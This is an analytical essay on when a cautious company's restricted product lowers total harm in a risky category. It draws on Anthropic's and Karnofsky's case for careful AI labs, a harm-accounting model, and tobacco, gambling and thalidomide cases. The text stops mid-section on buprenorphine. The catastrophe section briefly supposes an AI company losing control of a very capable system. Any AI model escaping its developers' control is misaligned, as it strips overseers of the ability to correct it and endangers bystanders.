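# When a cautious company's restricted product reduces the total harm from a risky product category

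## The case for a cautious firm entering a risky market

Some products, such as strong painkillers and AI models that can find security holes in other people's software, can badly hurt their users or bystanders. A product category consists of all the products that serve the same use and carry the same kind of risk, whoever sells them. If a company thinks a category is dangerous, and others already sell in it or soon will, it can stay out, wait to see what rivals' products do, or campaign for rules that would bind every seller. It can also sell a limited version of its own, in the hope that the category ends up doing less harm than if the company had stayed out.

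A company that takes this last course, and puts more weight on preventing harm than its rivals do, is a cautious entrant. It sells a restricted product, which is one it has deliberately limited in who may use it, what it can do or how people get it. Some cautious entrants also campaign for rules. But unlike the other courses, selling adds to the supply of the thing the company fears.

### The argument in five premises

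The case for entry rests on some or all of these claims:

1. The product is coming anyway. Other companies sell it or soon will, and one firm's absence would not stop them or delay them much.
2. The entrant's version does less harm per user than the versions already on sale, counting harm to third parties.
3. Many of the entrant's customers would otherwise have used a more dangerous version.
4. The entrant's practices spread to its rivals.
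5. Being in the market buys things that an outsider cannot easily get: knowledge of the product, money, and a hearing when governments write the rules.

The claims in this argument do not all have to hold. Almost every version does need the claim that the product is coming anyway, because otherwise the firm introduces a new danger and has a large amount of harm to offset. If that claim holds, the firm could still do good in several separate ways. It could draw users away from worse products even if no rival ever copied it. It could set an example with a tiny market share. Even if it did neither, it could learn something about the danger that nobody else was in a position to learn. Making a safer version is not enough by itself, because a safer version sold entirely to new users adds to the total harm.

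Having several routes to its conclusion makes the argument stronger but also harder to evaluate, because someone who cannot defend one route can switch to another.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has published the fullest statement of the argument. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues mainly that safety research has to happen on "frontier" systems, the most capable in existence, and that this takes an institution that can work with large models and also put safety first. Anthropic gave four reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, a training method that reduces the need for human feedback. Researchers need to see how both the problems and the remedies change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous,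 Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because much of the research involves retraining a model or examining its internal workings.

The company acknowledged the downside in the same passage. It had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but also avoid being so cautious that careful researchers worked only on systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act, which is fair, though that leaves open how anyone would know when the balance was wrong.

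All this is an argument for building large models. It only partly supports selling them, since a laboratory can study a model that has no customers, as Anthropic did for a while in 2022. The case for selling needs other premises, chiefly that it brings in money and gives the company influence on rivals.

The value of entering also depends on how hard the safety problem is, and Anthropic set out three cases. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, what the company does matters little. If the problem is hard but soluble, the company's main contribution is to find safe ways of training powerful systems and to spread them. If the problem is essentially insoluble, its job is to gather evidence of that and "sound the alarm" so that the world can stop developing such systems. The company can do this only if it is willing to declare its own product line a mistake.

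The hope that a safe and successful company will push its competitors to become safer too is called a "race to the top". In *Two Anthropics*, an essay critical of the company, Dubach says Anthropic's founding argument depends on this idea and notes that it is still in the company's public materials. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, explained how the pressure should work in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that a company with a reputation for responsibility gets better recruits, so rivals who want the same people have to compete on responsibility and may come up with precautions that the first company never thought of. He also described a separate route, in which a company makes a particular safety measure so cheap that others have little reason to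 refuse it.

### Karnofsky's "successful, careful AI lab"

Karnofsky had made the general case two years earlier, before he worked at Anthropic, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He asked readers to imagine a lab that is at least moderately competitive and much more worried than its peers about AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. Such a lab could earn a lot of money and spend it on safety research. It could develop good security and governance practices, which other firms would find far easier to copy than to invent. It could give worried people experience and credibility that they would later use in government or at other companies. And it could do this while speeding up the field only slightly, "simply by not releasing anything that's more advanced" than what other labs had already released.

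Karnofsky also saw a larger potential benefit in a lead of several months, which could let a lab put its first roughly human-level systems to work on safety research before anyone else had such systems. Such a lead fits awkwardly with the promise of a small effect on the race, unless the lab keeps it private and sells only what others already sell. The lab would then have to pay for a frontier model while earning the revenue of an ordinary one, though he thought big profits were still possible.

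He acknowledged the weak points. His wife is Anthropic's president and cofounder, and he disclosed her large shareholdings in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He called helping AI labs the "trickiest and highest-downside intervention" on his list, because a lab can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether its leaders will stop when they should. He observed that until the systems are dangerous enough to kill on a vast scale, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast and raising money now to do good later.

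Anthropic's 2023 statement and Karnofsky's playbook base their case mainly on what the firm learns, earns and demonstrates. Neither puts much weight on drawing customers away from more dangerous models, although the equivalent would be the most natural argument for a safer medicine.

### Objections

Opponents object that every company in a race can truthfully say the others would continue without it. If each company treats this as an excuse, they all continue, and the dangerous product gets built with nobody feeling responsible. Some critics also reject the idea that a company can justify entering the market by calculating that its entry would reduce total harm. They argue that if several people are planning to kill a man, being the most likely to back out doesn't give any of them permission to take part. On this view, a rule against building something that might kill everyone is worth having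 precisely because people with money at stake calculate badly. Defenders answer that the comparison fails because a would-be killer's restraint normally leaves the victim alive, while a company's restraint may not change the outcome.

Karnofsky accepts the logic of the objection for cases like littering, where the world would be better if everyone who reasons as you do held back, but he denies that AI is such a case. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the leading players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, so their choices do not depend on his. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, he expected rivals to be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would welcome the slower pace in itself but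 still thinks the departures would be bad on net.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, pointed out that this may have been less true in 2019 or 2021, when there were only a few serious developers and their leaders were more anxious. Karnofsky agreed in part. He said withdrawal would have caused more delay then, but doubted that anyone would have made much use of the time. I think this concession matters when judging early entrants in any market, because "the product is coming anyway" can become true partly because earlier entrants, including careful ones, showed that the business was worth having.

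Events in 2026 cast some doubt on Karnofsky's claim that rivals have no wish to slow down. In July, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that employees of those companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". This suggests that more people inside rival firms would welcome a joint slowdown than Karnofsky supposed, and the more of them there are, the better the comparison with littering fits. But signing a conditional request commits the signer to little, and none of this shows that any rival would slow down because Anthropic did.

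Critics also object that a careful lab needs capital and talent, and will struggle to attract either if it says too loudly that everyone should stop until the product is provably safe. They argue that the lab therefore drifts into opposing any rule that would slow its current work, whatever its founders believe. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

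Anthropic's record on slowing down is mixed. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted developers to set up a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. That counts against the crude objection that a commercial lab can never support a slowdown. But the proposal concerned a future condition and required other developers to join. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, concluded that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it told investors it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI development. Critics who predicted that a careful lab would support a joint slowdown in the future but would not slow down alone now have so far been about right.

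Frank warnings do not seem to scare off investors. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (DMNews, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November on a prospectus containing that phrase. Mowshowitz, however, found the warning brief and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

Entry also lends a product respectability. When people known for their caution make it, lawmakers, customers and young engineers may see it as something responsible people make. Karnofsky sees a benefit in the credibility that worried people gain by working at a careful lab. Critics object that the industry gains credibility from them too, and both can be right. Critics add that closing a profitable business for fear of catastrophe would send a stronger warning than any report the company could publish while selling. Some also suspect that the warnings themselves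 are salesmanship. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the June call for a pause came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares.

### Four kinds of restriction

The strength of these objections depends partly on what the company restricts. It can restrict access, function, distribution or timing, and there are examples of each in AI.

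- Access, or who may use the product: in spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public, on the grounds that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Scientific American reported.
- Function, or what the product will do: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers make it much harder to trick a model past its safeguards.
- Distribution, or how people get the product: OpenAI at first withheld the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model. Weights are the files that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it and strip out its safeguards.
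- Timing, or when the product goes on sale: Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Limiting who can use the product, blocking some of its functions, and releasing it late with no improvement over existing products can each reduce the harm the entrant's own product does, but can also weaken the case for entering. People shut out by an access rule may go to a less careful seller, as may people who want a blocked function. A late product that is no better than those already on sale puts little pressure on rivals to speed up, but it may also give customers little reason to switch.

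### Why the counterfactual decides

Suppose a thousand people use a restricted product that does half as much harm per user as its rivals. If they would all have used a rival's product otherwise, the entrant has halved the harm from their use, but if they would all have used nothing, it has created all of that harm. The product, safeguards and customers are identical in both cases, so inspecting the product can't show whether the firm's entry reduced harm. That depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the firm had not entered.

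The other premises also depend on what would have happened without the entrant. If a safety practice spreads, the entrant deserves credit only if rivals would otherwise have adopted it later or not at all. A rival's hurried launch counts against the entrant only if the rival would otherwise have waited. Entering the market will also look better when compared with doing nothing than when compared with spending the same money and talent on a campaign for binding rules.

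Nobody can observe what would have happened if the cautious firm had stayed out, and the people who know the market best usually work for the companies in it. Karnofsky has disclosed his family's shareholdings, which give readers a reason to check his estimate of rivals' behavior against other evidence: when the rivals had planned to launch, where the entrant's customers came from, and what happened in other markets when a careful seller arrived or stayed away.

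## Adding up the harm before and after entry

How much that evidence matters depends on how the harms add up. Suppose that before the cautious firm enters, its rivals have Q users, and each user causes or suffers an average harm of h. The total harm is then Q × h.

Entry can change this total in several ways:

- The entrant gains C users, whose average harm is c.
- A share d of those users would otherwise have used a rival's more dangerous product. This is the displacement share. The entrant's other users would have used nothing.
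- The rivals' harm per user changes from h to h′, perhaps because they copy the entrant's safeguards, or because they cut corners to keep up with it.
- The rivals gain G users who would have stayed out of the category if the entrant had.

After entry the rivals have Q − dC + G users at harm h′, and the entrant has C users at harm c. Subtracting the original Q × h and rearranging gives:

Change in harm = C(c − d·h) + (Q − dC)(h′ − h) + G·h′

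The term C(c − d·h) is the harm that the entrant's customers do now minus the harm they would have done otherwise. The term (Q − dC)(h′ − h) is the change in harm from people who stay with rivals, and G·h′ is the harm from the rivals' extra users. If the sum is negative, entry reduced harm. Market growth is use of the category that would not have happened without the entry. It consists of (1 − d)C newcomers who use the entrant's product and G newcomers who use a rival's.

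The equation is true by definition and isn't a theory about how firms behave. Disagreements about entry are about what numbers to put in it.

### The break-even displacement share

If the rivals neither change their products nor gain users, the change in total harm is C(c − d·h), so entry lowers harm only when the displacement share d is greater than c/h. For example, if the harm per user is 10 for the rivals and 2 for the entrant, the break-even displacement share is 2/10, or 0.2.

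| Case | d | h′ | G | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the entrant's users come from rivals | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | −1,200 |
| A tenth come from rivals | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | +400 |
| Half come from rivals, who also become safer | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | −2,800 |
| The same, but rivals gain 300 new users | 0.5 | 8 | 300 | −400 |
| Half come from rivals, who become more careless | 0.5 | 12 | 0 | +400 |

In every row, the entrant's product does at least 75% less harm per user than its rivals' products, but its entry raises the total harm in two rows.

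The results are also sensitive to what rivals do, because most users are still with them. If only a tenth of the entrant's users come from rivals, its entry increases total harm, but a fall in rivals' harm per user from 10 to about 9.6 cancels the increase. If half come from rivals, entry reduces total harm, but a rise from 10 to 11.5 cancels the reduction. For a firm with a modest market share, a small effect on rivals can therefore outweigh the change in harm from its own customers. This is why economists' models of how rivals choose their safety effort matter here.

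### The risk/use equilibrium

This reasoning comes from tobacco research. In 2001 Lynn Kozlowski and other researchers described the "risk/use equilibrium", the point at which growth in the number of users exactly cancels the fall in risk per user. They were responding to a worry, which some of them had raised themselves, that nicotine gum and patches might attract so many new users that the population ended up less healthy. They replied that if gum and patches carried less than one ten-thousandth of the risk of smoking, use would have to grow more than ten-thousandfold to do equal harm. They did not expect more than about 35% of adults ever to use these products.

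Phillips (2009), in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching*, expressed the break-even condition above as a number of people. If a product has a fraction x of the risk of smoking, it takes (1 − x)/x new users to cancel the benefit of one smoker who switches. At 1% of the risk that is 99 new users, and at 5% it is 19. In the 5% case, one of the 20 users is a switcher, which is a displacement share of 5%.

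The most careful estimates are for Swedish snus, a moist tobacco that users hold in the mouth. *Assessment of Swedish snus for tobacco harm reduction* (Gartner, Hall and colleagues, 2007) used Australian death rates to estimate how many years of healthy life people lose to different tobacco habits. A 35-year-old man who keeps smoking loses about 5 years, while one who uses snus and has never smoked loses 0.28. About 17 men who would otherwise have avoided tobacco would therefore have to take up snus to cancel the benefit of one man choosing it over cigarettes. Across both sexes and the different kinds of user, the range was 14 to 25. This puts the break-even displacement share for snus at about 4 to 7%.

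If no smoker switches to smokeless tobacco, a single new user is enough to raise total harm. Some advocates have nonetheless read ratios like these as showing that a net harm is impossible. *Tobacco harm reduction*, a review that favors switching, argues that if smokeless tobacco is 50 to 100 times less hazardous than smoking, it would need 50 to 100 times as many users to do as much harm. That is correct for a world in which smokeless tobacco has replaced cigarettes.

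In a published debate, *Should the Health Community Promote Smokeless Tobacco (Snus)* (Gartner, Hall and colleagues, 2007), Simon Chapman and Becky Freeman argued for caution. They pointed out that cigarette companies were advertising snus for places where people could not smoke, which encourages smokers to use both products. A smoker who adds snus and smokes as much as before counts among the entrant's users but not among those displaced. Smoking bans might also have led some smokers to quit altogether, and snus would give them a way to carry on. *Is Smokeless Tobacco Use an Appropriate Public Health Strategy* (Tomar, Fox and Severson, 2008) reported that 40% of American men who used snuff occasionally, and 19% of those who used it daily, also smoked.

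The objection that would change the arithmetic most is that snus may lead people to cigarettes. Gartner and Hall left this out of their model, as they acknowledged. In the equation, these people belong in G because they become extra users of the more dangerous product. If one new snus user in twenty went on to smoke as a result, the number of new users needed to cancel the benefit of one switch would fall from 17 to about nine. If a third did, it would fall to between two and three.

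Researchers dispute whether using smokeless tobacco leads young people to smoke. Tomar and his coauthors describe a study that followed American boys for two years. Of those who had used only smokeless tobacco at the start, 58% were smoking by the end, compared with 24% of those who had used no tobacco. But boys who try one kind of tobacco might have tried the other anyway. When other researchers reanalyzed a similar survey and allowed for the boys' circumstances and attitudes, the link was no longer statistically significant. Tomar and his coauthors reply that the survey included too few smokeless users to rule out an effect.

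The displacement share for much the same product also varies between markets. Gartner and Hall noted that the share of people in Sweden who used tobacco stayed at about 40% while snus was overtaking cigarettes, which suggests that snus mostly replaced them. Tomar and his coauthors reported that snus use among young men in Norway rose from 9% to 21% between 1985 and 2002 while smoking stayed roughly constant. So a company cannot assume that a displacement share measured in one country will hold in another.

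### The same dispute over e-cigarettes

Researchers later applied this kind of accounting to e-cigarettes and reached opposite answers. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* modeled American use in 2014 and found a large net harm. According to the summary in *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products*, 2,070 additional adults would quit smoking, 168,000 additional young people would start, and the population would lose 1.51 million years of life. The model assumed that e-cigarettes were 95% less harmful than cigarettes. Lowering that figure to 50% raised the loss only to 1.6 million years, because almost all the harm came from cigarettes that the new smokers would go on to smoke.

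The result therefore depends heavily on whether vaping causes young people to smoke. When the modelers made that link 20% weaker, the estimated loss fell to 1.15 million years. Another criticism in the summary is that the model assumes only smokers who had tried to quit in the past year would switch, which keeps the estimated benefit small.

Other modelers assume that switching will be common. *Estimating the reduction in US mortality if cigarettes were largely replaced* (Lee, Fry and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that replacing most cigarettes with e-cigarettes would prevent between 1.6 and 6.6 million American deaths by 2100. These estimates depend heavily on the high displacement that critics doubt.

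In *Investigating the population health impact of an oral tobacco–derived nicotine pouch product*, the maker of a brand of nicotine pouches more usefully calculated how wrong its assumptions could be. It found that if adults kept switching at the rate it expected, the risk of young people taking up the pouches would have to rise by more than 4,800% to cancel the benefit. A company's forecast of how many smokers its own product will convert deserves some suspicion, but with a break-even figure, outsiders at least know which forecast to check.

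### Who a restriction turns away

So far we have treated all users as alike. But a small minority often causes most of the harm, and a restriction may push those users to other products.

Suppose the rivals' 1,000 users consist of 900 light users at a harm of 4 each and 100 heavy users at 64 each, so the average is still 10. The entrant again gains 400 users at a harm of 2 each, half of them from rivals, but its restrictions deter heavy users, so all 200 who switch are light users. Their departure removes 800 units of harm from the rivals, and the entrant's users add 800, so total harm stays the same instead of falling by 1,200 as in the table.

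The equation still holds because the rivals' average harm rises from 10 to 11.5 once so many light users have left. h′ therefore differs from h even though no rival has changed its product. An entrant that looked only at its own customers would see a safe product with safe users, and might take credit for the users' safety as well as the product's.

Online gambling in the Netherlands is an example, though the law imposes the caution there. Licensed sites correspond to the careful seller and illegal sites to its careless rivals. Deposit limits for licensed sites took effect in October 2024. Michel Groothuizen, chair of the Dutch gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, described them in IMGL's *Regulation and reality in Netherlands' iGaming* as a maximum of €700 a month per operator, and said average losses had since fallen by about a third. The regulator's *Factsheet monitoringsrapportage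 online kansspelen voorjaar 2025* (2025) shows that much of the fall came from accounts that lost more than €1,000. These were about 4% of accounts but supplied 73% of licensed sites' revenue before the limits and 23% afterwards.

Some of those gamblers seem to have taken their money elsewhere. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen voorjaar 2023* (2023) reported that 92% of players used only licensed sites, and that those sites were expected to take 86% of the money. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026) put the share of players at 91% in the second half of 2025, but the share of the money at only about 53%. A regulator that tracked only the share of players would have concluded that almost all of them were still protected. Evans (2026), in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*, reported a somewhat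 higher share of the money in October and noted that players on illegal sites were losing more on average.

The money figures are uncertain. The 86% was a commercial forecast, while the regulator's later estimate was based on how often people searched for illegal sites and excluded three sites whose search numbers looked manipulated. Ministerie van Financiën and Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* also records gambling tax increases from 30.5% to 34.2% in 2025 and 37.8% in 2026, which may have made licensed sites less attractive. The limits could still have reduced harm overall if enough heavy gamblers stayed on licensed sites and lost less. But the fall in average losses on those sites cannot show this, because the average falls whether heavy gamblers cut back or leave.

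Restrictions on medicines can have the same problem. When the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills harder to abuse, some users moved to heroin. The problem could be worse for an AI company that blocks help with computer attacks. The few people who want such help may account for most of the harm, and the block sends them to another seller, while the ordinary customers the company wins from its rivals were already doing little harm. The block is still worth having if other models are less useful to attackers, or if some attackers give up. But the company has no reason to count each customer it wins as a dangerous use prevented.

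### When one seller can cause a catastrophe

Adding up harm per user makes sense only if harm grows with use. It does not work for a disaster that any single seller could cause, such as an AI company losing control of a very capable system. What matters then is the chance that at least one firm causes the disaster. If firm i has a probability pᵢ of doing so, and the firms' failures are independent, the combined risk is:

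1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − Π(1 − p)

Suppose one firm has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a second firm with a 1% chance enters the market. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891. The total risk therefore rises from 10% to 10.9%, even though the new firm is much more careful. Its entry reduces the total risk only if the first firm's own risk falls below about 9.1%.

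If the danger comes from building the system, taking customers from the careless firm reduces harm only if the lost revenue makes it build less. Otherwise, the firm is as dangerous with 500 customers as with 1,000. Anthropic's and Karnofsky's arguments for careful AI labs rest mainly on research and on practices that others can copy, which could reduce this kind of harm. But nearly all of the reduction would have to come from those benefits.

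The more rivals a newcomer has, the less it needs to influence each one to offset its own risk. If five firms each carry a 10% risk, their combined risk is about 41%, and a sixth firm with a 1% risk adds only about 0.6 percentage points. The five would offset this if each reduced its risk from 10% to about 9.8%. But if the newcomer makes all five hurry a little, the extra risk from them could easily exceed the risk it brings itself.

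The formula assumes that firms fail independently, which is questionable. If all the firms rely on the same training methods and would fail for the same reason, the newcomer adds less risk than the formula implies. In the extreme case, the newcomer would fail only if the careless firm had also failed, so it adds no risk. A careful firm might also help the others by discovering the shared flaw first. These possibilities favor entry, but supporting them requires an argument about how the systems fail, and a firm's claim to be careful is not enough.

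Entry can also change ordinary and catastrophic harm in opposite directions. In the table's best case with unchanged rivals, entry reduced harm by 1,200 units. If the same entry raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points, it would increase total expected harm whenever the catastrophe was worse than about 133,000 units, or some 13 times the category's total harm before entry.

### Harm and welfare

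Lower harm also doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare, because people benefit from using these products. In the case where a tenth of the entrant's users came from rivals, total harm rose by 400, but 360 people used a product they would not otherwise have had. If each of them gained a little more than 1.1 units of benefit, people would be better off overall, setting aside any change in benefit for the 40 who switched.

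Phillips makes this argument for nicotine. People who reject smoking as too dangerous but take up a safer product have presumably decided it is worth the remaining risk. He points out that a cure for lung cancer would probably increase smoking too, and nobody thinks that is a reason not to look for one. Gartner and Hall add that smokers have a right to accurate information about safer products, whatever the effect on total use.

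The argument is strong for an informed adult who bears the risk alone. It is weaker for a teenager who becomes addicted, and it fails for bystanders, because a customer's willingness to buy doesn't show whether they would agree. A catastrophe would fall mostly on bystanders. On this account, a company can also reduce harm by blocking useful functions and still leave its customers worse off. Critics and defenders of entry should therefore say which total they mean.

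### What would have to be measured

The entrant's own harm per user, c, is harder to measure than it looks because it depends on how people use the product. Gartner and Hall note that smokers of "light" cigarettes inhaled more deeply and blocked the ventilation holes, so a product that tobacco companies promoted as safer did not reduce their risk. Even for snus, which people have used for decades, Gartner and Hall took the risk estimates in their model from a panel of experts.

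To estimate d, a researcher must find out what customers would have used otherwise. Past purchases help, although a customer who switched from a rival may have been about to quit anyway. Sales data can also help. *Sales of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Cigarette Sales* found that e-cigarettes did replace cigarettes in the United States, but also mentions a study of e-cigarette taxes that found no substitution. Experiments are better where possible. Tomar and his coauthors describe a Danish trial that offered smokers group support, either alone or with smokeless tobacco. The smokeless tobacco group did better at seven weeks, but the difference at six months was not significant, with 23.1% of that group not smoking, compared with 20.8% of the others.

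To measure h′, a researcher needs records of harm from rivals' products before and after entry, adjusted for any change in who uses them. To measure G, the researcher has to estimate how fast the category would have grown without the company's entry, and follow newcomers long enough to see whether they move on to something worse. That can take a long time. Chapman (2007), in a reply to readers of *Should the Health Community Promote Smokeless Tobacco (Snus)*, warned that nobody would be able to assess the benefits of such experiments with tobacco for 30 to 40 years. There is no record of a catastrophe that has never happened, so any value of p is a judgment based at best on near misses and tests.

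A company with a limited research budget should usually estimate d and G first. Once its product is clearly much safer than the alternatives, a more precise estimate of c makes little difference. In the e-cigarette model, a tenfold increase in the assumed harm of vaping raised the total loss by only about 6%.

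## Taking users from the more dangerous product

A company can rarely observe what its customers would have used otherwise. Researchers can get a better idea when the supply of a product changes suddenly, by tracking use of the more dangerous alternative. Such changes have occurred with thalidomide, treatment for heroin dependence, television downloads and the painkiller OxyContin. Governments imposed the restrictions in some of these cases and companies did in others, but in all of them users decided whether the restricted version was good enough to switch to.

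### Thalidomide and the buyers' clubs

Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1956 and later in dozens of other countries. A single dose at the wrong point in pregnancy can deform an embryo. By the time manufacturers withdrew the drug in the early 1960s, it had left some 10,000 children with missing or shortened limbs and other defects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declined to approve it. Doctors became interested in the drug again when they found that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy, and again in the 1990s, when it seemed to help people with AIDS who had mouth ulcers or were losing weight dangerously.

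Americans could not get thalidomide legally outside trials and a few special programs. Some turned to buyers' clubs, groups that imported unapproved medicines for seriously ill people. According to *Thalidomide Gets Strict FDA Approval*, a news story archived by the Media Awareness Project, clubs in New York and San Francisco were buying the drug in Brazil, and reports of this led the FDA to invite the drug company Celgene and others to apply to sell it. The New York Review of Books dates the invitation to 1995.

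The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped run a public workshop on thalidomide in September 1997. The official summary, NIH's *Thalidomide* (1997), reports that Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's center for drug evaluation, described the dilemma that severe restrictions might lead to wider use under uncontrolled conditions, through buyers' clubs and the sharing of pills. Randolph Warren, who headed a Canadian association of people disabled by thalidomide, said its members feared unregulated access even more than regulated access. A physician from the American Medical Association warned that doctors would get around a system that took too much time and paperwork. The mother of a man with HIV described how her son had made the switch the FDA hoped for, first taking thalidomide smuggled from Brazil and later obtaining it through an FDA scheme for individual patients.

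The FDA approved Celgene's product in 1998 for the leprosy complication, with controls called the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety, or S.T.E.P.S. Every doctor, pharmacist and patient had to register. Sexually active women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control, take a pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting the drug, and keep taking tests during treatment. These rules were strict, but less so than those of the earlier American program for leprosy patients, which had required women who could become pregnant to be sterilized or stay in the hospital. Pink Sheet's *Can A REMS Block A Generic?* reported that Celgene later argued the system was too complex for generic versions to be approved.

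The safety record was very good. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reviewed about 124,000 patients who registered between September 1998 and the end of 2004, including some 6,000 women who could become pregnant. Seventy-two of these women tested positive for pregnancy, but 69 of the results were false. Two of the other three became pregnant before they received the drug. The third tested negative at first, stopped treatment when a later test was positive, and miscarried.

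The closest comparison is with Accutane, an acne drug that also causes birth defects. Its manufacturer, Roche, ran an education program for doctors and patients. At the NIH workshop, Allen Mitchell of Boston University reported 623 pregnancies during treatment among 210,009 women, or 7.7 for every 1,000 years of use. At that rate, 6,000 women who each took thalidomide for six months would have had about 23 pregnancies. But women with cancer are less likely to conceive than women with acne, so the difference is not all due to S.T.E.P.S.

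Other checks on the record are less complete. Boston University's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program*, a survey of patients, recorded no pregnancies among the 26,655 who enrolled while the survey was compulsory. Once it became voluntary, only about 47% of the patients contacted enrolled. Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid* reported two pregnancies among users' partners in the first year. Both were conceived more than a month after treatment ended, when the label no longer required contraception.

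These figures show that a company can sell thalidomide to more than 100,000 people with hardly any of the injuries that made the drug notorious. They are much weaker evidence that Celgene took users from the clubs. None of these studies counted how many people used the clubs before and after 1998, and the FDA was also taking legal action against the clubs, which could have shrunk them anyway. From mid-2001 onward, more than 88% of Celgene's thalidomide went to cancer patients, so most of its customers cannot have come from clubs that served people with AIDS.

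The clubs may not have been causing many birth defects either. Only 72 of the 500 patients in an FDA database of thalidomide trials for HIV were women. If the clubs' members were also mostly men, a legal product could have prevented few exposed pregnancies among them.

The better argument for Celgene's entry is that a black market might have developed without it. Once doctors learned that thalidomide helped cancer patients, far more people would have wanted it, and smugglers could have supplied some of them. Celgene's own patients had so few injuries that its entry would have reduced total harm even if only a tiny share of them would otherwise have taken smuggled thalidomide. This is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how many cancer patients would have bought the smuggled drug.

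### Weaker controls in Brazil

Brazil, where the clubs got their thalidomide, had allowed the drug for leprosy since 1965. It isn't on open sale there. One public laboratory makes it, and government health programs distribute it under rules that look strict. But Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues (2011), in *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, noted that until 2010 there was no information on exactly where the roughly four million tablets distributed each year ended up. New rules in 2011 required a national register of patients. De Jesus, Santana and Leite (2020), in *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, found that the health ministry still had no working register and that some clinics were dispensing the drug without the required accreditation.

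Children continued to be born with thalidomide injuries. De Jesus and her coauthors list 33 Brazilian cases between 1969 and 1995 and several more after that. In 2005 a woman had a child with malformed limbs after taking tablets meant for her husband, who had leprosy. In 2006 a 17-year-old who had taken her mother's cancer medicine gave birth to twins with defects. Neither woman was the patient, so a pregnancy test at the pharmacy would not have protected her. Woodcock had worried about this kind of pill-sharing, but here it happened because the controls were too weak to keep track of the tablets.

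Vianna and colleagues looked for a wider effect by comparing hospital records of births in 1982–1999 with those in 2000–2008, after the government had approved more uses for thalidomide. Limb defects of the kinds the drug causes rose from 1.92 to 3.10 per 10,000 births. Some of the hospitals were specialist centers, and doctors may have been sending them more pregnancies with abnormal scans, which could have inflated the increase. Without those centers, the rate rose from 1.59 to 2.18, and the margins of error overlap. Genetic conditions can produce the same defects. When the researchers examined 16 affected babies closely, they ruled out thalidomide in seven, lacked the information to judge another seven, and suspected it in two, whose mothers both denied having taken it.

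De Jesus and colleagues describe a later study of all Brazilian births between 2005 and 2010, which found more of these defects where the government had distributed more thalidomide. The authorities learned of five more women who had used the drug while pregnant between 2015 and 2018, after the stricter rules came in.

The individual cases are better evidence than the hospital statistics. Even so, the comparison with the United States is not a clean test of the two systems, because only 5% of American patients were women who could become pregnant, and the share is probably higher among people treated for leprosy. The Brazilian cases do establish that a restriction has to cover what happens to a product after the sale, since a rule about who may receive a drug does little if nobody knows who takes it.

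### Buprenorphine in France and the United States

The main danger of loose rules for thalidomide was that the wrong people would take it. Officials who regulate treatment for heroin dependence have also had to worry that strict rules would leave people using heroin.

Buprenorphine is an opioid that holds off withdrawal and cravings. It activates the brain's opioid receptors only partially, which makes an overdose less likely than with heroin or methadone, the older treatment. Doctors prescribe it to people already dependent on opioids. The displacement share should therefore be high from the start, because these patients would usually be using heroin or something like it otherwise. The main leak is resale to people without a prescription. *Advances in the treatment of opioid use disorders* describes one remedy, a version that also contains the opioid blocker naloxone to discourage people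 from injecting it. This version had a lower street price than the one without naloxone.

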